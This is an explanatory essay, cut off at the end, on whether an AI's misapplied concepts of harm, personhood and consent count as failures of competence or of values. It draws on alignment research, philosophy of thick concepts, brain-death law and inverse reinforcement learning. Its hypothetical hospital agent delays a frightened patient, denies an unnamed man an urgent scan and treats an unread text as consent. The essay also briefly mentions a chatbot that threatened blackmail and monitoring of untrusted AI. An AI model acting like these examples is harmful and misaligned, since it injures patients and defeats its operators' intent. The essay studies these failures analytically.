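# How misapplied concepts can turn good values into wrong actions in AI systems

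## What is the difference between an AI's competence and its values?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to, commonly distinguish a system's *competence* from its *values*. Its competence is what it knows, recognises and can do, whatever it is trying to achieve. Its values are the outcomes it is disposed to bring about or avoid for their own sake. A chess program that loses because it calculates badly lacks competence, while a strong program that a programmer has set to lose on purpose is competent but has an unusual aim. Words like "want" and "try", applied to a machine, describe the outcomes it tends to work towards across many situations and don't imply that it is conscious.

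Fixing a lack of competence seems to require more knowledge or skill, while fixing bad values seems to require a different aim. Some errors don't fit neatly into either category. A system may be disposed to avoid harming people and have all the relevant facts, yet still hurt someone because it counts different things as "harm" or a "person" than people do. People disagree about whether such an error is a failure of competence, values or both, and the answer depends partly on how one defines the two terms.

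### Trying and succeeding

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), offers an influential way to distinguish an AI's competence from its values. It defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H, the person or organisation A acts for, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition does not require A to succeed.

Christiano's model for an aligned AI is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant could misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants on a particular day. The assistant could know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee it but know too little about H to see that it is bad. An assistant asked to build an aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by accident. The assistant is still aligned in all these cases, because Christiano uses "aligned"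 to describe only motives. Teaching the assistant more about H would improve its work without making it more aligned.

The definition depends on a philosophical distinction between *de dicto* (of what is said) and *de re* (of the thing) readings. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H in fact prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do "what H wants", because that is how A understands its goal. On the de re reading, A is trying to buy apples, which is not what H wants. Christiano chose the de dicto reading, so the apple-buyer counts as aligned. He accepted that one could defend the other reading, but disliked it because it would include many problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He also accepted that an aligned AI can make "moral or psychological errors" and that correcting them is mostly not part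 of alignment, which matters a good deal for misapplied concepts.

In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the property the more specific name *intent alignment*. His stereotypical example of the opposite was an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. Intent alignment is also different from sharing the operator's values. A contractor who works for a wage, for example, can try to do what the client wants without caring about the client's project.

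Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. A system's motive need not match what its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise their number of descendants. Christiano thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome. He also conceded that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H at all. So at least one kind of recognition has to be in place before anyone can speak of motives. This leaves open how to judge a system that recognises its operator but fails to recognise a harm or a person.

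Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later went to Google DeepMind, restated the proposal in a comment as a way of dividing the whole problem of safe AI into *motivation* and *competence*. Motivation means building a system that tries to do what we want, and competence means making it able enough to succeed. Shah contrasted this with an older division, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then find a way to optimise for it. A slight flaw in that definition can have very bad results, because a powerful optimiser will push hard wherever the definition differs from what we actually want. Shah expected the newer division to be more forgiving, since a well-motivated system's mistakes would probably be small and much less likely to end in something like human extinction. He added that people already manage the motivation half, since it is easy to imagine a human who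 sincerely tries to help but very hard to imagine one who could work out the best possible behaviour for somebody else's goals.

Shah also listed drawbacks, mainly that the split is informal, whereas the older scheme could use the mathematics of expected utility. Two other researchers, Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy, disputed whether the line is clean and whether the urgent problems are all on the motivation side. How much misapplied concepts matter depends largely on whether errors of competence stay small, as Shah expects. That is plausible when an assistant confuses apples with oranges, but less obviously so when an assistant with great power has a faulty idea of who counts as a person.

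### Concepts and what falls under them

A *concept* is a capacity to sort cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, and to reason from that sorting. Its *extension* is the set of things it applies to. Suppose a hospital ward uses the concept of a sibling to decide who may visit. The extension includes adopted brothers and sisters. If a clerk knows that the patient's parents adopted a visitor as a baby but turns the visitor away as "not a sibling", the clerk has all the facts but has *misapplied* the concept by leaving out a case that belongs in its extension. Admitting an old schoolfriend as a sibling would be the opposite misapplication. A stepbrother who joined the household at seventeen is a *boundary case*, where people who share the concept hesitate or disagree, and it may be wrong to call either decision an error.

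A *representation* is an internal state of a system that stands for some feature of the world. In a neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, it is typically a pattern of activity, which is a set of numbers the network computes from its input. A system can represent a feature relevant to a concept without having the concept itself. For example, a network might have a pattern that very reliably tracks whether a patient is frightened, but that has no influence on which outcomes the network classifies as harmful. Finding this pattern would show that the information is present, but would not be enough to show that the network has the ordinary concept of harm.

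### One postponed appointment

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that can act through software as well as answer questions, to manage its appointments. The agent's job is to keep the clinics running, and it tries to avoid harming people. But three of its concepts are odd. It counts only bodily injury as harm, only people named in its records as persons, and silence as consent.

A woman has an appointment on Monday to hear the result of a biopsy. The result is clear and the agent can read it, but she doesn't know it yet. The agent moves her appointment back three weeks to make room for another patient, so she spends those weeks believing she may be dying.

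One possible explanation is that the agent had a false factual belief. Someone had wrongly noted in her record that a doctor had already phoned her with the good news, so the agent predicted that she wouldn't be distressed. If the entry were corrected, the agent would leave her appointment alone.

An agent can also go wrong by misapplying a concept to facts it already knows. Here the record is accurate, and the agent predicts the three weeks of dread in some detail. But it counts only bodily injury as harm, so it finds no harm in the delay. More information about her state of mind would not change the decision, because the agent already expects the dread.

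The remaining explanation is that the agent has the wrong aim. It predicts the dread and classifies it as harm, but moves the appointment anyway because its aim is to keep the appointment book full.

All three produce the same calendar entry and the same frightened woman. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. According to the paper, inferring misalignment from harm turns the term into a catch-all for failure, when it should be a property that one can test independently. In the hospital, an investigator would have to look at what the agent predicted, how it classified what it predicted, and what it did in other cases.

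Even with those questions fully answered, it may be hard to tell whether the agent with the narrow concept of harm lacks competence or has different values. Christiano's list of things an aligned assistant can get wrong distinguishes failing to foresee a side effect from failing to recognise that the side effect is bad, and attributes both to missing knowledge. The agent's treatment of dread looks like the second. If the agent is trying to avoid whatever the hospital would count as harm, but has a poor idea of what that covers, its error is one of competence, like the apple-buyer's. If training instead gave it a plain aversion to bodily injury, with no reference to anyone's notion of harm, then "harm" is only an observer's label for that aversion. In that case the agent isn't mistaken about anything, and its aversion to injury and indifference to terror are part of its values. The two agents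 could run the clinic identically for months. Harm may also be a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once, in which case deciding what counts as harm already depends partly on what one cares about.

### The man without a name

The agent's concept of a person leads it to do something worse. An ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no papers. The triage note lists a suspected brain bleed and a request for an immediate scan, but the field for his name is empty. An outpatient with back pain has a routine scan booked at that time. The agent correctly predicts that the bleeding will continue and damage the man's brain. Its concept of harm is not at fault, because it covers bodily injury. The agent keeps the outpatient's slot because moving her would mean another day of pain for a person, and it doesn't count the unnamed man as a person.

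The agent's mistake could reflect a gap in its competence or a flaw in its values. It may have learned a crude proxy for personhood, much as a new clerk might take "patient" to mean "entry on the patient list", and a single correction might fix this permanently. But whose injuries a system avoids is also a large part of its values. If a human administrator reasoned this way about people without papers, few colleagues would blame a gap in vocabulary. Both explanations fit the same facts, and they lead to different predictions about how the agent will treat the next unnamed patient after someone corrects it about this one.

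Consent is even harder to judge, because silence sometimes counts as agreement. A committee chair who asks for objections and hears none may go ahead. The agent considers a physical risk acceptable if the patient has agreed to it. It texts a man that it will postpone his hernia operation by two months unless he objects. Waiting carries a small risk that his bowel becomes trapped. The message is marked unread in the log, but the agent takes his silence as consent and gives his slot away.

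Perhaps the agent has applied a sound convention to a case it doesn't cover. Christiano allowed for a similar mistake, since an aligned assistant has to judge when a question is worth the interruption and can wrongly decide not to ask. A less innocent possibility is that the agent's concept of consent was shaped by what it was rewarded for. Treating silence as consent is convenient for a scheduler because every unanswered message frees a slot. If training rewarded the agent for full clinics, its concept of consent may have become this broad because a broader concept earned more reward. In a human, we would call this motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence to favour a conclusion one finds useful. The mistake would then be in the agent's concept, but its aim would be the cause, so correcting the concept alone might not last.

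### How developers sort such errors

Organisations that build and assess AI systems classify errors like these differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a wide definition, under which a system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which nobody had intended. By that definition, the hospital agent is misaligned if it tends to make any of these decisions, whether or not it is trying to help.

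OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, had separate headings for "misaligned goals" and "execution errors". The first included misunderstanding the task, as when a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. The second covered mistakes in carrying out a task the assistant understands, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The document therefore classed misunderstanding as a problem with goals, whereas Christiano treats it as compatible with alignment. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new list of risks merges the two headings into one class of failures that originate with the model, though Mowshowitz would have kept them apart. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial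 AI*, says models should understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, which depends on a model's grasp of concepts at least as much as on its motives.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent. A system that makes a mistake does not know that its outputs will have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The hospital agent knows that the woman will be terrified but does not class terror as harm, so it is hard to say whether it knowingly causes harm. A footnote partly supports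 saying that it does. The paper uses "know" very broadly, and counts as misaligned a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Some honest moral errors therefore count as misalignment under this definition, while Christiano's can let them pass as aligned.

Whether a failure is classed as a mistake or as misalignment affects how developers try to prevent it. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their plan because, where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering should work for AI as it has for human error. They briefly mention more capable systems, keeping AI away from extreme stakes, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and staged deployment. They give most of their attention to misalignment, which they address through better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and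 access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. If an agent's faulty idea of a person is classed as a mistake, it is left to ordinary testing, which will find it only if somebody thinks to include a patient without a name.

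## Can harm, personhood and consent be recognised without making value judgements?

The hospital agent foresaw three weeks of dread and did not class it as harm. If anyone could learn to recognise harm from the facts alone, the agent lacked knowledge that a better description of harm would supply. But perhaps nobody can recognise harm without some sense of what is bad for people. In that case no description would be enough, and the agent seems to have lacked something more like a value.

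Philosophers have debated a general form of this question since the 1950s, usually about concepts such as cruelty, courage and chastity. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams named them *thick* concepts in 1985. Calling an act selfish, for example, both criticises it and says that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. *Thin* concepts such as good, bad and wrong carry much less description, or none.

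### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument against splitting evaluative concepts into a fact and a value goes back to a 1981 paper by the philosopher John McDowell. His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. On the version that R. M. Hare defended, someone who calls an act courageous detects a descriptive feature of the act, one that is there whatever anybody values, and adds approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument against this, which goes roughly as follows:

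1. Suppose an evaluative concept splits into a purely descriptive part, which covers exactly the same cases as the concept, and an attitude towards those cases.
2. Then someone could learn the descriptive part alone, and could tell which new cases the concept covers without understanding why its users care about them.
3. For at least some evaluative concepts, nobody could do this.
4. So those concepts do not split in this way.

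Most of the dispute is about step 3, which McDowell supported with a thought experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates it with the word "chaste". An observer has watched a close-knit community use the word for years but has never tried to understand the sexual morality behind it. A young widow then dances with a stranger at her sister's wedding. Members of the community can ask whether this offends against whatever they admire in chastity. The observer has only a record of past verdicts and some outward similarities between cases, which may support either answer.

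Williams thought that a good anthropologist could anticipate how people will use such a word without sharing their values, but only by grasping "imaginatively its evaluative point". McDowell's observer hasn't tried to do this, and so could do better without coming to share the community's values.

The proposed explanation for the observer's failure is that evaluative concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that the cases they cover have nothing in common that can be described without making a value judgement. Mocking a stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car, telling a frightened man the truth and refusing to tell him can all be cruel. A list of these acts might match every past use of "cruel" and still give no rule for classifying a new case.

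The claim that cruelty is shapeless is stronger than the claim that no description gives the *meaning* of "cruel". "Water" doesn't mean "H2O", yet chemists discovered that the two terms refer to the same stuff, so a chemist could sort samples of water without knowing the everyday word. If cruelty is shapeless, no similar discovery is possible, because no description picks out all and only the cruel acts. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that this was McDowell's real point, and that he meant it to apply to evaluative concepts in general, including thin ones. Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some descriptive way. On that view, the observer should treat exact duplicates alike, but this is little help with a new case.

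Hare thought step 3 was false. He wrote that hard-bitten people who don't value kindness can still recognise the qualities that others call kind, and can predict that others will call a newcomer with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumes one can see the relevant similarity without evaluating anything, which McDowell denies. Blomberg also puts the burden of proof on Hare, who needs every thick concept to split, so McDowell needs only one that doesn't. Even so, Blomberg finds McDowell's argument surprisingly weak for one that philosophers use so often, because it rests on a contestable intuition about what an imaginary observer could do.

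Blomberg mentions an argument by Jonathan Dancy that connectionist models, an early family of neural networks, show how a learner could master a shapeless concept from examples, without a rule that anyone can state. This doesn't refute McDowell, because a language model may not be the kind of observer he describes. The text it learns from is full of people's evaluations and their reasons for them, so a model that applies "cruel" well to new cases may have learned what people object to in cruelty, which McDowell's observer never tried to learn.

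### Splitting a concept and keeping the evaluation

Most of McDowell's opponents agree that the outsider would fail, but deny that this makes thick concepts impossible to split. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka published the most detailed version of this reply in 2009. They suggest that a thick concept may contain a description with a gap in it, which only an evaluation can fill. Their analysis of justice in distribution, slightly simplified, is:

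*x* is just if and only if *x* is good and has, as a distribution, some properties that make any distribution with them good. The definition doesn't name these properties.

The descriptive part of the concept of justice limits it to ways of distributing things, so an outsider can work out that a tax schedule might be just and that a sunset can't be. To know which tax schedules are just, the outsider would also have to know which properties make a distribution good. The description doesn't include that information, so it is incomplete even though it is quite separate from the evaluation.

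Elstein and Hurka think the descriptions of many virtues and vices contain an additional evaluation. On their account, a courageous act is good because someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh that harm. One therefore has to judge what is worth the risk before one can say what type of act courage involves.

Roberts concludes that the disentangling argument works only against analyses in which the description covers exactly the same cases as the concept. It doesn't work against Elstein and Hurka's analysis, or against analyses on which whether a feature counts for or against something depends on context. Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, gives the example of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may not apply the word to the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, even though he was fat, because they admire him too much to sneer. Their attitude therefore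 helps determine whom the sneering word covers.

Roberts also notes that an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's allows each thick concept to have a fixed set of underlying descriptive properties, though an outsider would be very unlikely to find them without using the insiders' evaluations. Whether finding them without those evaluations is impossible or only very hard matters a great deal for a machine that learns from far more examples than an anthropologist could collect.

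Pekka Väyrynen defends the more radical view that evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning at all. On his view, people usually convey the evaluation when they use the word, much as a speaker can convey impatience by asking what time it is. Part of his case comes from people who reject the outlook behind a word. Those who see nothing wrong with overt sexual display won't call a show lewd, but they also hesitate to say that it is *not* lewd, since the denial seems to concede that lewdness would be a fault. If the condemnation were part of what people assert when they call a show lewd, denying that it is lewd should remove the condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person might give up the values associated with a concept and still keep the concept, which would suggest that the evaluation was never essential to it.

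### Are harm, personhood and consent thick?

Harm, personhood and consent fit this debate less neatly than the virtues and vices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts murder as a thick concept because calling a killing murder seems to condemn it. Calling something harmful is milder, since one can say that a fair prison sentence harms the prisoner without criticising the judge. Still, whatever harms people seems to be bad *for them*, and Elstein and Hurka's pattern suits this well. On that pattern, an event harms someone if it changes their life in some way that is bad for them, and the definition doesn't list the ways.

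Almost everyone would count burns and broken legs as harms. It is less clear whether a man's friends harm him by mocking him behind his back if he never finds out, and further facts about the mockery won't settle the question. The woman's dread is a clearer case, since almost everyone thinks that weeks of terror are bad for a person.

"Person" can be evaluative even though it neither praises nor criticises. Often it just means a human being, and a lift engineer can count the persons in a lift without holding any moral opinions. In other sentences it means a being that it would be wrong to kill, or whose injuries matter for their own sake. The unnamed man in the ambulance was a person in both senses, but one sense can apply without the other to embryos, to patients who have permanently lost consciousness and perhaps to some animals.

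Consent is the most factual of the three, since it depends on what people agreed to, what they knew and whether anyone threatened them. It still involves value judgements about conditions such as *enough* information and *undue* pressure, on which there is a large legal and psychological literature. The agent made a more basic mistake when it treated an unread message as agreement. Recognising that mistake doesn't require a theory of undue pressure, because a patient can't agree to a proposal he has never seen.

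All three concepts therefore seem to be partly thick. People can recognise many ordinary cases by their descriptive features, but how they classify unusual cases depends more on what they care about.

### Two poisons and a paperclip

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, reached a related conclusion without referring to thick concepts. He began with the example of poison. Nobody could tell that hemlock is poisonous and carrots are not just by looking at them. One has to find out what a dose does to a human body. Poison is therefore a complicated category, but it still seems testable, since the person who takes the dose either dies or doesn't.

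The test fails when it is unclear what counts as dying. Yudkowsky imagined one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing if a hospital supplies nutrition. He expected people to call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, even though both destroy an organ and leave the body breathing. He explained the different labels by saying that we care much more about brains than about kidneys.

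The distinction may also help with prediction. Someone with one kidney carries on much as before, while the victim of the brain poison will never speak again, so even an observer with no concern for people would have a reason to separate the two. But the word "fatal" also groups the brain poison with poisons that stop the heart, which an observer interested only in breathing and pulse would have no reason to do.

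Yudkowsky's real-life example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Some people asked whether removing it would be murder. Yudkowsky objected to treating the answer as obvious, whether because she had human DNA and so was a person, or because her cerebral cortex had wasted away and so she was not. A scan can show how much of the cortex remains, but people have to decide whether that is what matters. Yudkowsky called a category *unnatural* when its boundary depends sensitively on one's exact values, and thought that most of the things people value for their own sake are categories of this kind.

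Even a trivial goal can produce the same difficulty. Suppose designers want an AI to make paperclips as an end in itself. They show it paperclips and near misses such as staples, and find that it sorts further examples as they would. They then make "paperclip" its goal. Later the AI considers making paperclip shapes the size of molecules. The designers never thought of these and would have decided on reflection that they weren't real paperclips, but the AI fills the universe with them.

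A person who is unsure whether an odd piece of wire is a paperclip can check whether it holds papers together, because people want paperclips for that purpose. An AI that values paperclips for their own sake has no such test. It would have to know what its designers would have decided about a case they never considered.

One proposal is to have the AI ask its designer and go by the answer. Yudkowsky replied only with a hint to look again at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". The proposal replaces one category with several, each with its own boundary cases. It is unclear whether the AI has really *asked* if it words the question to get the answer it prefers, or whether a simulated copy of the designer still counts as "me". The hospital agent had a small version of this problem when it asked a man about his hernia operation and treated his silence as a yes.

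Asking for consent can still be useful. A nurse can usually tell whether a patient has said yes, and "saying yes" may be a much easier category to teach than "harm". Recognising consent is hardest for a system powerful enough to change the person it is asking.

### Categories that follow the world

The blogger Zack Davis, who draws heavily on Yudkowsky's work, argued in 2021 that category boundaries can depend on values without people being free to draw them wherever they like. He treats a category as a tool for prediction. You notice a few features of an object, assign it to a category and infer the features you haven't seen. Some categories allow measurably better predictions than others.

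Suppose you have to guess a number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely. Your best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half of the possibilities but only reduces the error to 5. Learning whether it is in the lower or upper half also rules out half of the possibilities, but reduces the error to 1.25. If you care about the size of the number, high and low are better categories than odd and even.

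Davis's main example is a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects containing vanadium ("bleggs") from red cubes without it ("rubes"). With eight grades of blueness, eight grades of egg-shape and a yes or no for vanadium, there are 128 possible combinations. The categories blegg, rube and other capture the whole pattern with only 57 numbers, because within each category the features vary independently. Learning an object's category reduces the expected squared error from 13.63 to 1.38. When Davis redraws the boundaries so that some objects fall on the wrong side, learning the category reduces the error only to 4.12.

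Someone who profits from the worse categories might still prefer them. Davis imagines that the engineer who programs the sorter has a stake in the supplier, and that the factory pays two dollars for each object labelled a blegg and one dollar for each rube. The engineer then earns more by drawing the boundary so that extra objects count as bleggs. Davis calls this deception, or self-deception when people bend categories to fool themselves. On this account, the hospital agent's concept of consent looks suspicious. Grouping patients who agreed with patients who never saw the message makes it harder to predict who will object, but it frees appointments.

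Davis's argument has less force against the agent's concept of harm. Davis accepts that values help decide which features are worth predicting and how much each error matters. A chemist with no interest in human health would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. In a discussion with a reader, Davis considered a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fireplace. The device belongs with real fireplaces if you care only about the experience, but not if you also want heat. In the same way, an agent that cares only about bodies can sort bodily injuries from everything else with great accuracy. Its category follows the structure of the world, but only for the features it was built to track, and Davis's method can't show that those were the wrong ones.

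### How American law defined death

The modern definition of death shows what happens when the features that people track stop occurring together. For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and brain function failed close together, so it hardly mattered which of them defined death. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how mechanical ventilators changed this in the mid-twentieth century. Hospitals began to see patients whose hearts were still beating after their brains had stopped working.

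In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead if they had no brain-stem reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and a flat electroencephalogram, the record of the brain's electrical activity. According to Clinton, the committee's main reasons were practical: the burden of treatment on patients and families, and the cost to the health system. The change also helped transplant surgeons, because removing organs from a body with a beating heart would not kill a donor who was already dead.

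In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. His family, who had not consented, later sued for wrongful death. The case depended on whether Tucker was classified as dead before the surgeons operated. They won in 1972 because the court held that he was, given the state of his brain.

Clinton finds that there were three main positions on when a person is dead by the end of the 1970s. Paul Byrne and colleagues held that patients were alive unless the whole brain had been physically destroyed, since a loss of function might not be permanent. The philosopher Robert Veatch held that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, even if the brain stem still keeps the body breathing. Others took a middle position, that death requires the loss of all brain function.

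Part of this dispute was about facts, such as whether doctors could be sure that an unresponsive patient had no consciousness left. But Byrne and Veatch could have agreed on every fact about a patient and still disagreed about whether the patient was dead. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* similarly argues that the Harvard committee supplied criteria but not the coherent concept it also needed to explain why the failure of one organ is the death of the whole organism.

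The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, the model law that most American states adopted, took the middle position. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. The presidential commission that supported the act avoided the philosophical question because it wanted wording that every state could accept. Yudkowsky's brain poison is fatal under Veatch's definition but not under this law, because the part of the brain it spares belongs to the brain stem.

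*The Enigma of Brain Death* recounts that the act relied on the belief that the brain holds the body's functions together, so the rest of the body soon dies without it. During an attempt to revise the act, which began in 2020, it became clear that a body can stay biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. This undermined the old rationale, but the drafters still had to decide whether to abandon brain death or find another justification for it.

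Some of the questions before the drafters were very narrow. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* asks, for example, whether "all functions of the entire brain" includes the release of a hormone that regulates water balance, which the standard medical tests don't check. A laboratory can measure the hormone, but the result won't show whether its release should count as a sign of life. The drafters could not agree, and they suspended their work in 2023.

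### Ignorance and values in the same mistake

Väyrynen's view best supports a clean split between competence and values. If the evaluation isn't part of what "harm" means, an agent could in principle identify every harm correctly and care about none of them. Misclassifying the dread would then be a failure of competence. But this requires harms to share some pattern that an agent could learn without evaluating anything, and defenders of shapelessness deny that they do.

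On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, errors that look alike can have different sources. An agent that doesn't know that a patient is frightened, or doesn't realise that a man learns nothing from a message he hasn't read, is ignorant of a fact, and information would correct its error. An agent that knows about the fear but doesn't see that it is bad for the patient has made an evaluative error. The hospital agent makes both kinds of mistake, so information alone may not be enough to correct it.

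If harm is shapeless, the concept has no separate descriptive part to teach, and anyone who recognises new harms must have some grasp of what people value. But they need not share those values. Williams's anthropologist can predict when people will use the word "chaste" without admiring chastity, and a skilled torturer understands cruelty. So even if harm is shapeless, a system may only need to understand values to apply the concept competently, without adopting them as its own aims.

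Blomberg questions this reply because it is unclear what it means to grasp an evaluation "imaginatively" without either accepting it or having a description that covers the same cases. One possible answer is that the anthropologist simulates how members of the community would react and infers their verdict from that, as a novelist might with a character. A machine could perhaps do the same with people's reactions to harm. If that answer fails, a system that recognises harm reliably must already share some of our values, and the split does not hold here.

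In boundary cases, somebody may have to choose a rule before any classification can count as an error. A hospital can tell its agent to follow the 1980 act, which Veatch would have thought too strict and Byrne too lax, but medical data alone would not have led the agent to that rule. Byrne and Veatch would both have called the man without a name a person, because he was alive and nothing suggested that he had permanently lost consciousness, so his is not a boundary case.

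## How does an error in a concept change what a machine pursues?

A mistake about concepts can change what a machine pursues in two ways. A machine that learns its values by watching people may misjudge how they see a situation and so learn the wrong values. Or it may have the right values but rely on a classifier (a component that sorts cases into categories) that labels some harmful plans as harmless. Both can be written as short formulas, which help show when a small mistake stays small.

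### Inferring what people want from what they do

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action. In chess the reward is easy to write down as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward that would train a robot to scramble an egg is much less obvious. *Inverse* reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from what they do, on the assumption that their actions score fairly well on it.

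The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

Suppose an observer watches someone follow a path ζ, which is a sequence of situations and actions, and wants to know how likely a reward function R is. Bayes' rule gives:

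P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here P(R) is how plausible R was before the observer saw anything. P(ζ | R) is the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken this path. The standard method calculates it by multiplying together the probabilities of the individual actions:

P(ζ | R) = ∏ π(a | s; R, T)

In this formula, π is the probability that someone who plans well for R would take action a in situation s. T is the *transition function*, which gives the probability that each action leads to each new situation.

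Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A driver on a coastal road, for example, may love the sea or hate motorways. The observer must also assume something about how people turn wants into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of this would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, so the models researchers use are simple and always somewhat wrong. One easily missed simplification is that the standard method uses the true transition function T, which assumes that the person knows what each action leads to.

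### Alice and the bakery

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption. In its example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can only reach by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know this and goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

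Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a *construal*, and write it as T̃. Their observer infers the reward function and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

P(ζ | R, T̃) = ∏ π(a | s; R, T̃)

The actions now have to make sense given what the person believed, whether or not it was true.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that when Alice thinks a bakery and a fast-food place are both accessible, she picks her favourite nine times out of ten. When she thinks only one is accessible, she goes to that one. On Monday a street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. On Tuesday and Wednesday she is in other parts of town, where the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she gets fast food.

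An observer who assumes that she knows about the buildings compares two explanations for her three choices. If she prefers the bakery, the probability of those choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. With equal starting odds, the observer is 90% confident that she prefers fast food.

An observer who allows for ignorance considers two more explanations. If Alice prefers the bakery and thinks the buildings are locked, the probability of her choices is 0.9, because fast food seemed to her to be the only option on two of the days. If she prefers fast food and thinks they are locked, the probability is 0.1. When all four explanations start equally likely, the two in which she prefers the bakery end up with a combined probability of 83%.

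This depends heavily on Monday's trip, without which the second observer would give the bakery only 36%. Joint inference still requires an observation of Alice in a situation where her ignorance makes no difference.

### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues tested the method in small grid mazes. Blocks of nine squares represented buildings, and lighter squares called notches represented the unlocked ones. They simulated four kinds of walker. Each kind preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. Each kind walked through three mazes.

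When the walker used the notches, the standard method and the joint method did about equally well. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% of them identified the walker's preference, compared with 98–99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four data points, one per scenario. The instructions told participants that walkers might not notice the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. The study is therefore good evidence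 that people can account for someone's ignorance when prompted, but weaker evidence that they do so spontaneously.

The researchers also told the machine which feature of the maze a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that such a hard-coded model would be inadequate in real settings, which have countless features. Having the machine infer the model instead creates a different problem. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that some useless explanations will always fit if a learner infers both a person's reward function and their way of making decisions from the same behaviour, and favours the simplest overall explanation.

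Whether Alice has misapplied a concept is also debatable, since she only lacks a fact about a door. In a better example from Rane and colleagues, someone who has no concept of a bike lane may stand in one, and a naive observer might infer that they want a bicycle to hit them. A construal can represent this mistake because the concept of a bike lane helps to predict where bicycles will go. But suppose Alice knew that the building was unlocked and thought that walking through it would be trespassing. She would be right about where the door leads, and the formula would have to include her idea of trespassing in her reward function. The model can therefore represent concepts that help people predict what will happen, but it has no separate way to represent the evaluative side of a concept like harm.

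### How much could a wrong construal cost?

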